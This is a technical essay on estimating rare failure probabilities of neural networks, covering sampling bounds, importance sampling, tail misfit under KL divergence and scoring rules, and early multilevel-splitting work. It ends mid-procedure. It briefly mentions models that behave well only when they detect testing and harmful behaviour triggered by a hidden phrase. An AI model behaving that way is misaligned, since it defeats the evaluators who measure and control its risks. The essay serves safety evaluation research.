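# Estimating rare events in neural network behaviour: why a good overall fit is not enough

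## What is being estimated, and where sampling runs out

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics for outcomes too infrequent to count easily, such as the failure of an insurance company or a blackout across an electrical grid. The same problem arises with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers tune the weights on example data until the network can do a task such as recognising images or writing text. The network may then work on almost every input but, once in a million runs, produce an output its developers want never to occur. Ordinary testing mostly examines the common outcomes (the body of the network's behaviour). The dangerous output is among the rare ones (the tail), where the usual method of running the network many times and counting takes too many runs to be practical.

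### The formal problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem with three ingredients. The input distribution D is a specified source of random inputs. The model M turns an input x into an output M(x). The check C reads the output and returns 1 if it has a certain property and 0 if it does not. The event C(M(x)) = 1 is the target behaviour, and the number they want is its probability when x comes from D:

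P(C(M(x)) = 1), x drawn from D.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, M is a small language model, a network that takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and outputs the next one. M computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Normally it would convert these logits into probabilities, but Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit. The target behaviour is that M outputs one particular token, so the check is simply whether that token has the highest logit.

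*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a far more ambitious check, a detector that flags any suggestion from a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that is likely to cause large-scale harm. Wu and Hilton, who did their work at the same non-profit, note that even a vague event such as "the model writes buggy code" can be defined formally. The event occurs if a second language model, asked whether the code contains bugs, gives a reply that ends in yes. The second model's mistakes then become part of the definition. If it wrongly flags one clean program in 10,000, the measured probability can hardly fall below 10⁻⁴, however good the code, so for rare events the check has to be much more reliable than the model under test.

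The choice of D matters as much. A network's failure probability is defined only relative to a source of inputs, so the same network will have one figure for customers' emails and another for prompts from a red team, the people a developer asks to provoke failures. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team as a D. The failure probability is then the chance that the team's next attempt succeeds, which is well defined even if every attempt so far has failed.

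### Two sources of randomness

The input is random, and the model's answer to it can be too. Most deployed language models sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Wu and Hilton remove this second source of randomness by always taking the top token (temperature 0), so all the randomness in their problem comes from the input distribution D. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead fix one query and estimate how often the model answers it harmfully. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability, written e(x) here for a query x. The overall probability of a harmful answer is the average of e(x) over inputs x drawn from D.

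Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same research, that one can count the random bits behind each answer as part of the input, which makes M deterministic again. This removes the distinction formally, but it is still useful in practice. Imagine two models that each have an overall failure probability of one in a million. Model A has a 10⁻⁶ chance of failing on any given query, while model B always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest. Asking each query once cannot tell the two models apart. Repeating a query can, because a user who asks model A the same question a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure, whatever the question, while model B will fail either every time or never. A developer could repair B by blocking the queries that fail, but this would not work for A, because any query can fail.

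Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the general bookkeeping for test scores, and it carries over to failures:

total variance = variance over inputs of the average result + average over inputs of the variance between answers.

Wang calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise. Model A has no data noise and model B has no prediction noise, but the total is about 10⁻⁶ for both. Drawing more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise, so it would not improve an estimate for model B.

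### Why tiny probabilities matter

Developers test their models on far fewer queries than the models later receive. Jones and colleagues say that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. United Nations University reports in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* that ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, from about 700 million weekly users. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

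Angell and colleagues use a smaller example. With a million queries a day and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per query, the model fails once a day on average. Their formula treats this average of 1 as the chance of at least one failure. The actual chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, on any given day, and 99.9% over a week. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the same rate means 2,500 failures daily, yet a test of 1,000 queries would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing even one failure. Whether 2,500 failures are tolerable depends on the behaviour. That many rude replies would not stop a product's release, but working instructions for a nerve agent could.

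Very small probabilities also matter because the inputs can change, which Hilton considers the main reason to care about them. Suppose a model fails on one unusual kind of request, which makes up a millionth of the test distribution. If that kind grows to a thousandth of real traffic, failures become a thousand times more common even though the model hasn't changed. An adversary can cause such a shift on purpose, but it can also happen innocently. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query with no hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The Alignment Research Center also worries that attackers may search with more resources than the testers had, and that a model may behave well only while it detects that it is being tested.

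A listener at Hilton's talk asked why a probability under an ordinary distribution D should be any guide to an adversarial one. If the new distribution makes no input more than K times as likely as D did, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of K. A model that fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰ under D therefore fails with probability at most one in a million under any shift with K up to 10,000. For a model that fails with probability 10⁻²⁰, the same limit holds for K up to 10¹⁴. The difference between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ therefore matters in practice, even though no user would notice it under D.

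The guarantee is weak against someone who composes one particular long prompt, because that exact prompt may have had a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under D, or zero. Hilton replied that D should be broad. Testers who cannot write a convincing fake newspaper from the future can randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, and hope that the model treats some of the results as real. The guarantee then depends largely on choosing D well, and there is no formula for doing so.

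### What a clean test proves

Naive sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, draws n inputs from D, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction that produce the target behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, this estimate is usually zero, even if the true probability is not.

If the true probability is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. Any larger p would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule for n above 30 to fellow surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

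Ten thousand clean runs of a model are thus compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures per million queries. Lowering the bound to one per million takes three million clean runs, and one per billion takes three billion. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot show it. Wu and Hilton observe that a sample average that is almost always 0 does not help distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

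The rule also requires independent draws from D, a requirement testers can easily violate. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 different queries with 100 answers each. For a model like B above, whose bad queries fail every time, this is equivalent to testing 100 queries once each, so the bound on the share of bad queries is 3%.

Measuring a small probability takes more runs than bounding it. Owen (2018) shows in *Monte Carlo* that after n runs, the observed fraction of failures has a relative error of about 1/√(np), where p is the probability of failure. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p runs, enough to see about a hundred failures. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, that is 10¹¹ runs.

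### Importance sampling

Statisticians have long addressed this problem with importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal distribution, that makes the event common, and then correct the estimate for the change in distribution.

Write p(x) for the probability of input x under D, q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and I(x) for the indicator that equals 1 when x triggers the target behaviour and 0 otherwise. The wanted probability μ is a sum over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

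μ = Σ p(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x).

The right-hand side is an average under q, so we can estimate it by drawing n inputs from q, counting each hit as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1 and each miss as 0, and dividing the total by n. A hit that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal q than under D counts as 1/1000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever the event can happen under D.

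The choice of q affects only the spread of the estimate, but can affect it enormously. The variance of a single draw is Σ p(x)² I(x)/q(x) − μ². It is zero if q is D restricted to the event, because every weight then equals μ and one draw gives the answer. We normally can't use this proposal, since writing it down requires already knowing μ. But we can aim for a proposal that resembles it by making all the failing inputs more likely by about the same factor.

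A textbook case shows how much there is to gain. Let Z be a standard normal variable, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the event be Z > 5. Its probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so naive sampling needs about 350 million draws for a 10% error. Now draw from a normal curve centred at 5 instead. About half the draws exceed 5, and dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight

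w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

If the first three draws are 4.6, 5.3 and 6.1, the first is a miss and contributes 0. The second contributes e^(−14), or 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the third e^(−18), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The average contribution is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is close to μ, but only by luck. The number of draws needed for a reliable estimate depends on the average squared contribution of a draw, which is e²⁵ · P(Z > 10), or 6.68μ². Dividing by μ² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.68 per draw, so a relative standard error of 10% takes 5.68/0.1², or about 570 draws. Naive sampling would need roughly 600,000 times as many.

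This works only if the proposal covers the whole event. If the event is changed to "Z is above 5 or below −5", its probability doubles. With the same proposal, the formula is still unbiased, because the curve centred at 5 extends below −5, but a draw lands there with probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so in practice none ever will. The estimate settles at half the true value, repeated runs agree with one another, and the error computed from the draws is still about 10%. Owen gives a two-dimensional version in which an automatic search for a good proposal finds one of two failure regions and misses the other, so the estimate is too low by about half. If q is exactly zero on part of the event, no number of draws will recover that part's probability.

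A standard precaution is the defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share of the draws from D itself. If that share is one tenth, no weight can exceed 10, so a single stray hit cannot dominate the total. The mixture does little, however, to find events that the other draws miss. In the two-sided example, the draws from D would reach the left tail about once in every 35 million draws overall, because they amount to naive sampling with a tenth of the draws.

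Uneven weights often reveal a poor proposal. Owen describes a software project of ten tasks with random durations, and asks how likely it is to take more than 70 days when the average is about 18. Stretching all ten durations fourfold makes long projects common, but one of the 10,000 draws then carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was worth about as much as five equally weighted draws. Stretching only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the entire project, worked well: 200,000 draws gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of about 1%. The first proposal had also stretched six tasks with less bearing on the outcome, which made the weights uneven. There are many more ways to make this mistake with a prompt of thirty tokens.

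It is easy to see where the event lies on the bell curve, but for a language model somebody has to find it. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is therefore at least as hard as searching for an input that triggers the behaviour. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, just as with naive sampling. An estimator also needs a fair sample of all such inputs, whereas an attacker needs only one. Hilton warns that a proposal concentrated on a tiny subset of the failures produces huge weights and an unreliable estimate.

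But each run of a network produces logits and activations (the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer), not just a yes or a no. Naive sampling ignores these numbers and records a 0 whether the target token's logit is just below the highest or ranks ten-thousandth. One could instead fit a distribution to them over a few thousand ordinary runs and estimate the probability of the rare event from the distribution's tail, even if the event never occurs in those runs.

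## Why a model can fit well overall and be wrong about rare events

A distribution fitted to a few thousand ordinary runs usually describes the common outcomes well, because they make up nearly all of the data. Its estimate of the probability of a one-in-a-million event can still be wrong by a factor of thousands. This can happen because the usual measure of fit gives rare events almost no weight, because two curves can agree in the middle and differ in the tails, because the data contain no example of the event, or because events that look unrelated happen together. This section uses "the truth" for the actual distribution of a network's behaviour and "the fit" for the distribution used to describe it.

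### Rare events hardly count in an average

The standard measure of the distance between a truth P and a fit Q is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the true probability of outcome x and Q(x) is the fitted one, with each outcome weighted by P(x). It is measured in nats and is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere. Developers train language models to minimise log loss, the average of −ln Q(x) over real text. Log loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the fit, so minimising one minimises the other.

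Suppose a failure has a true probability of 10⁻⁴ and the fit puts it at 10⁻⁹. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the fit is then 0.00105 nats. The failure contributes 10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁵), or 0.00115 nats, and the absence of failure contributes −0.00010, because the fit makes it slightly too likely. A fit that gives a fair coin a 52.3% chance of heads has the same divergence. The error about the coin would rarely matter, but someone relying on the fit for the failure would expect one failure in a billion queries and get about 100,000. For the failure to contribute a whole nat, the fit would have to give it a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁷.

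Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe what the average leaves out. The KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio. They also look at the tail of that ratio, which they call the coverage profile: the share of true outcomes whose probability the fit understates by a factor of N or more. They prove that

share understated by a factor of N or more ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

For a KL divergence of 0.00105 nats and N = 100,000, the limit is 10⁻⁴. The example above has exactly this share, so it is as bad as a divergence of that size allows. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require a divergence a hundred times smaller. For long texts, the limit can become too loose to be useful, because the divergence generally grows with length. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the formula then allows the fit to understate the probabilities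 of 95% of all texts by a factor of 100,000.

Chen and colleagues also trained networks on a graph reasoning task and found that the KL divergence fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was a better predictor than KL divergence of which version of a network would find a correct answer within N attempts.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran into this difficulty while designing a method for describing a network's activations as sums of features, which are directions in activation space that may correspond to properties of the input. The method chooses the features that minimise KL divergence. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical inputs, so the minimisation may leave it out. If the feature is active on one input in a million and the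 fit puts it at one in a trillion, the error adds only 0.000013 nats to the divergence. When the number of features is limited, almost any feature that improves the description of ordinary inputs will be chosen instead. More data would not help, because ARC's method computes a bound on the divergence from formulas, without sampling, and so already takes the rare inputs into account. ARC would like a loss that is more sensitive to the differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, but how to define one is an open question.

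### Curves that agree in the middle

When we fit a curve to data, the family of curves we choose largely determines what the fit implies about values beyond the data. Student's t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. Scaled to variance 1, it looks much like a standard normal. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this pair to test methods of comparing forecasts. If the t-distribution is the truth and the normal is the fit, the KL divergence is 0.047 nats. The chance of exceeding a given value under each distribution is as follows.

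| Value exceeded | Student-t (truth) | Normal (fit) | Truth ÷ fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0013 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.000032 | 56 |
| 6 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290,000 |

This mistake is easy to catch. Each draw provides 0.047 nats of evidence on average, so a thousand draws would be enough to tell the two curves apart. A smaller departure from the normal curve is much harder to detect. Suppose draws come from the normal curve 99.9% of the time and from the t-distribution the remaining 0.1%. The KL divergence is then at most 0.000047 nats, so 10,000 draws provide less than half a nat of evidence on average, which is too little to distinguish this mixture from the normal curve. Yet the chance of exceeding 6 is still about 290 times what the normal curve implies.

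According to *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an essay on predicting the largest value in a sample, human heights follow a normal curve only within two or three standard deviations of the mean. The curve therefore understates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are. Modelling the tail separately, even crudely, can improve forecasts of these extremes.

### What the data cannot show

Suppose two fits agree on everything except some events with a combined probability of p. By the same formula as for a clean test, the chance that N draws contain none of those events is 37% if p is 1/N, 90% if p is 1/(10N), and 99% if p is 1/(100N). A sample with none of these events gives almost no reason to prefer either fit.

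No statistical test can reliably distinguish two distributions that differ only in events unlikely to appear in the sample. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For any test that uses N independent draws, the chance of a positive result differs by at most Nδ between them. Suppose one network fails with probability 10⁻⁸ and another, otherwise the same, never fails. With a million draws, the chance of a positive result differs by at most one percentage point between the two networks, so the test is little better than guessing. The limit also applies to tests that use logits instead of yes-or-no outcomes. Beyond the highest logit in the sample, the fitted probabilities come from the assumed shape of the curve.

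Chen and colleagues work through the simplest case, an event that either happens or does not, where the fitted probability is the observed frequency. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴ and each sample has 10,000 draws, 37% of samples contain no events. The fitted probability is then zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. They see this as partly good news, because even an infinite divergence may reflect a mistake about only one outcome in 10,000. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, language-model training improves coverage faster than it improves KL divergence. This is useful for their question, which is whether a model can produce good answers at all, but it is less reassuring when the one outcome in 10,000 that the model gets wrong could be catastrophic.

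### Events that happen together

A fit can be right about every property of an output separately and still be wrong about how often the properties coincide. ARC's *Competing with sampling* imagines a catastrophe detector that gives a positive result only when three conditions all hold, each of which has a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

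Naive sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find this. ARC estimates that measuring the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million runs, though the result would be rough. Reducing the error to 10% on each condition takes about 100 million runs, which is still ten billion times fewer than naive sampling needs.

The multiplication is valid only if the conditions really are independent. If the same inputs satisfy all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. In general,

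P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Even a weak connection can change the answer by a large factor. If B holds in 1% of the cases where A does, and C holds in 1% of the cases where A and B both do, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100 million times the figure under independence. The correlation between A and B is only about 0.01. An analyst would need about 100 million runs to collect a hundred cases of A, and could expect B in one of them. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example with 20 features, each active on 1% of inputs. The probability that all 20 are active is 10⁻⁴⁰ if they are independent, but 1% if a single cause activates them all.

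In the three-condition example, ARC supposes that the analyst has established independence by understanding the network's structure. Someone who has only samples may check for correlation instead, but zero correlation does not establish independence. For example, let X be a standard normal variable, and let Y equal X if a fair coin lands heads and −X if it lands tails. Y is also standard normal, and its correlation with X is zero. If X and Y were independent, the chance that both exceed 5 would be 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The actual chance is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, half the chance that X exceeds 5, because both exceed 5 only when X does and the coin lands heads.

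Checking that every pair of conditions is independent would not be enough either. Three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, can be independent in every pair even if the third always holds when the other two do. Any two then occur together with probability 10⁻¹², and so do all three. That is a million times the 10⁻¹⁸ obtained by multiplying the three probabilities.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticize one of Wu and Hilton's methods for falsely assuming independence. The method whitens a language model's activations, transforming them so that their components have equal variance and no correlation, and then recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent. Whitening would guarantee independence if the activations were jointly normal, but real activations have heavy tails and extreme outliers that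 can remain after whitening. Parulekar and Liu found that the distortion mostly led to overestimates of rare events, though a false assumption of independence can bias an estimate in either direction.

### Scoring forecasts of the tail

If the usual measure of fit ignores rare events, an obvious response is to choose a different measure. Statisticians have studied this question for weather and economic forecasts, which they judge with scoring rules. A scoring rule S(F, y) gives a penalty to a forecast distribution F when the outcome turns out to be y. It is proper if the true distribution G has the lowest possible expected penalty:

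average of S(G, y) ≤ average of S(F, y) for every F, when y comes from G.

It is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches this minimum. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), a forecaster does best by always saying 0%. If the penalty is the squared difference, the best report is 30%. Squared difference is therefore proper and absolute difference is not. The logarithmic score, −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density, is proper too, and the extra penalty for an imperfect forecast is on average exactly the KL divergence. A third proper score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), adds up the squared error over all thresholds z:

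CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that changing the score does not solve the problem. If some forecast F has a heavier tail than the true distribution G, then under any proper scoring rule there is a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to G's. Their proof mixes a small share λ of F into G. As λ shrinks to zero, the expected score approaches the best possible value, but F still accounts for almost all of the mixture's tail far enough out, however small λ is.

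For example, suppose the true distribution is standard normal and the forecast is a mixture of 99.9% standard normal and 0.1% the t-distribution from the table. The forecast density is at least 99.9% of the true density everywhere, so the expected logarithmic score is worse by at most −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. But the forecast overstates the chance of exceeding 6 by a factor of about 290, and the chance of exceeding 10 by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

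The theorem concerns how a tail behaves as the threshold goes to infinity, which is more than most users need to know. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical questions often involve a high quantile, such as the level that losses exceed once in a thousand days, and that scores can assess quantiles. Given enough data, a proper score can also assess the probability of one fixed target behaviour. The practical warning is against treating a good overall score as evidence of a good tail, and it still applies to recent work. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates neural networks' probabilistic predictions for tables of data, lists as a limitation that small differences in expected score need not mean similar tails.

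Judging forecasts only on the extreme cases can favour a worse forecaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a predictable part and a random part. One forecaster used the predictable part correctly. A second, the "extremist", also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the correct forecaster had a mean logarithmic score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against the correct forecaster's 2.30.

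Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If a judge multiplies each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, a forecaster's best strategy is to report a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of the true density g(y). If the judge counts only outcomes above a threshold, the best strategy is to predict with certainty that the outcome will exceed it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who predicts a disaster that never comes is not penalised, because nobody evaluates the forecast. Similarly, a review of risk estimates that covered only AI systems that later failed would favour an estimator that called every system dangerous.

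The dilemma also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they looked only at the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

A partial remedy is to attach the weight to the threshold z, where the forecaster cannot exploit it:

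threshold-weighted CRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

This score is proper and counts every case, including those where nothing extreme happened. With weight only on thresholds above 1.64, the correct forecaster in the simulation scored 0.018 and the extremist scored 0.575. A third forecaster, who ignored the predictable part, scored 0.019. The weighted score penalised the exaggeration heavily but barely separated a well-informed forecast from an uninformed one.

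Weighting also fails when the sample has no outcomes above the threshold. The score then reduces to ∫ (1 − F(z))² dz over thresholds beyond the data, which is smallest for the forecast with the lightest tail. A forecast that rules out the event gets a perfect score until the event happens. When Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution, the weighted scores identified the better of two forecasts less and less often as the threshold rose, and eventually almost never. They also cite the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which shows that the most powerful test for deciding between two fully specified distributions, when one of them is true, compares their total log-likelihoods on all the data. The ordinary logarithmic score makes this comparison.

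In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) extend the negative theorem by showing that it still holds when several scoring rules are used at once. They propose checking the tail directly, by testing whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and whether the amounts by which they exceed it are distributed as forecast.

They tested this on 81,548 rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two of the forecasting methods corrected a weather model's output by fitting a curve to past data. One used a logistic curve, and the other used a generalised extreme value curve, which comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Both methods were fitted by minimising the ordinary CRPS. The logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better, so they would have won a standard comparison,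 but their tails were much too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, statistical tests rejected them on both questions, with p-values so small that they were computed as zero. The extreme value forecasts did far better, though not perfectly, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.83.

However, the check needs data from the tail. About 0.5% of past measurements, or roughly 400 of the 81,548 cases, exceeded 15 millimetres. Neither question can be answered for a failure that has never occurred.

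### Language models and rare text

A language model is itself fitted to human language, so it can make the same kinds of error. Most text consists of sentences that are individually very unlikely, so the tail matters even in ordinary use. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, created an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, which let them compute the exact probability of every sequence. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

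The new models gave most of the test sequences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sequences. The error on the training sequences shrank almost to zero after about five passes through the data, so the problem did not show up in the training results. With 30 million training sequences, the error on new sequences was smaller, but it levelled off before reaching zero. To find which sequences were getting too much probability instead, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The models gave the resulting nonsense too much probability.

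These were small models by today's standards, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial language probably has less structure than a real one. Later work suggests that increasing model size alone helps only slowly. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied models of up to about 70 billion parameters, comparing each model's log loss on human text with its entropy, the average of −ln Q(x) over text the model generates. The two should be equal, but in models without further training for chat, the entropy rose as the generated text grew longer. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the gap by only about 11% on two collections of ordinary text, though it roughly halved the gap on computer code.

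Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple theory in which a model goes off course when it produces an item it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such an item after training on m examples falls as m^(1/α − 1). For code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times more data makes the chance ten times smaller. For a collection of stories with α of 1.11, the same increase only halves the chance, because a larger sample from a heavy-tailed distribution keeps bringing in new rare items.

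They also found that training a model to follow instructions lowers its entropy but worsens its log loss, and that the largest models tuned this way now have too little entropy. Their measure is an average over whole texts, so it does not give the error for any particular rare sentence, but it suggests that a language model's probabilities are an unreliable guide to how often people write rare things. Those probabilities do determine exactly how often the model itself writes them.

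### When the body does inform the tail

Ordinary data can still be very informative about rare events if the chosen family of curves is correct. Suppose a logit follows a normal curve, and an analyst estimates its mean and standard deviation from 10,000 runs. The error in the mean is about 1% of a standard deviation, and the error in the standard deviation is about 0.7%. Together they produce an error of about 27% in the estimated chance of exceeding the mean by six standard deviations, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Naive sampling would need about 14 billion runs to match that accuracy.

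The risk is that the assumption is wrong. If the logit follows the t-distribution one time in a thousand, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 290, and the analyst will still report an error of 27%.

In the rainfall study, Allen and colleagues fitted the extreme value curve with an ordinary overall score, mostly to unremarkable days, and still got a reasonable tail because that family of curves suited rainfall. LeBrun and colleagues' results show that a suitable family may not be enough. Some of their models had the same architecture as the model that defined the artificial language, so they could have matched it perfectly, but they did not do so after training on a finite sample. These models had over a hundred million parameters to estimate, compared with two for a normal curve.

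Data on common events can help estimate the frequency of rare ones when the same mechanism produces both. If a model's harmful answers come from the same random choice of words as its mildly objectionable ones, the frequency of the mild ones is evidence about the frequency of the harmful ones, and it makes sense to extrapolate. If the harmful answers come from a separate mechanism that is inactive on ordinary inputs, such as one activated by a hidden trigger phrase, ordinary runs provide no information about them. The data alone usually cannot distinguish these cases. An analyst needs some other reason to believe in a common mechanism, such as knowledge of how the network works or a successful extrapolation to events that are rare but still frequent enough to count.

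### Which tail matters

An activation vector has hundreds or thousands of components, and its distribution has a tail in every direction. Most of these tails are irrelevant to any given question. A fit could misestimate how often a model answers in rhyme by a factor of a million without affecting a safety decision, but the same error in estimating how often it gives instructions for a weapon could be disastrous. KL divergence treats the two errors alike if the events are equally rare, because it doesn't measure how harmful each outcome is.

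Suppose an assistant gives a wrong date in one answer in a thousand, which costs the user a dollar, and causes $100 million of damage in one answer in ten million. The expected cost per answer is a tenth of a cent from wrong dates and $10 from the rare damage. A fit that put the probability of the damage at 10⁻¹² would miss almost all of the expected cost, but its KL divergence would be only about a millionth of a nat.

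The cost of a wrong estimate matters as well as the cost of the event. Parulekar and Liu use a known result that describes every smooth proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event by a weight function ω(t) over probability levels t. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the extra penalty is

∫ |t − p| ω(t) dt, over all t between p and q.

A constant weight gives squared error, and the penalty for mistaking 10⁻⁴ for 10⁻⁹ is about 10⁻⁸. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the KL divergence, and the penalty is 0.00105, as before. The weight 1/t² gives the Itakura-Saito loss used by Wu and Hilton, and the penalty is about 100,000. All three scores are proper, so each is lowest when the estimate is exactly right, but they can rank two wrong estimates differently.

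A developer could choose the weight to suit a decision. If the rule is to withhold a model whenever its failure probability exceeds one in a million, mistaking 10⁻⁹ for 10⁻⁷ doesn't affect the decision, but a developer who mistakes 10⁻⁵ for 10⁻⁷ will release a model that should have been withheld. A weight concentrated at t = 10⁻⁶ penalises only the second mistake. Parulekar and Liu draw a similar conclusion about choosing an estimation method. Auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, while a team that must investigate every alarm may prefer one with less bias, even if it sometimes underestimates.

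We can use a better score to rank estimates once we know the true probability, but it does not supply the missing observations of the rare event. To get those, an estimator has to direct its runs towards that specific event.

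## Two early cases: image classifiers and simulated agents

Two papers from late 2018 present ways to direct runs towards rare failures. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) worked mainly on image classifiers and used a score of how close the network was to a mistake. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) worked on simulated agents and knew only whether each run had failed, so they used earlier, weaker versions of the same agent to learn where to look for failures.

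### How much of the neighbourhood is bad

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers in formal verification try to prove that no such change exists within a given distance of an image. Webb and colleagues argued that this proof takes too much computation for many networks of practical size, and that if a bad input does exist, the result doesn't show how common such inputs are. Verification gives the same result for a network that misclassifies one nearby image in a trillion as for one that misclassifies a third of them.

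They asked instead what share of the nearby images the network gets wrong. Their input distribution D is uniform over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each image x gets a score,

s(x) = highest logit among the other classes − logit of the original class,

and the target behaviour is s(x) ≥ 0, meaning that another class has caught up with the original one. If the network is confident about an image, the score might be −12, while −1 would be a near miss.

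### Multilevel splitting

To estimate very small shares, Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to study the transmission of particles. It breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given that s reached the last threshold before 0).

With typical settings, the procedure is as follows.

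1. Draw 10,000 random images from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the highest-scoring tenth of the images reach.
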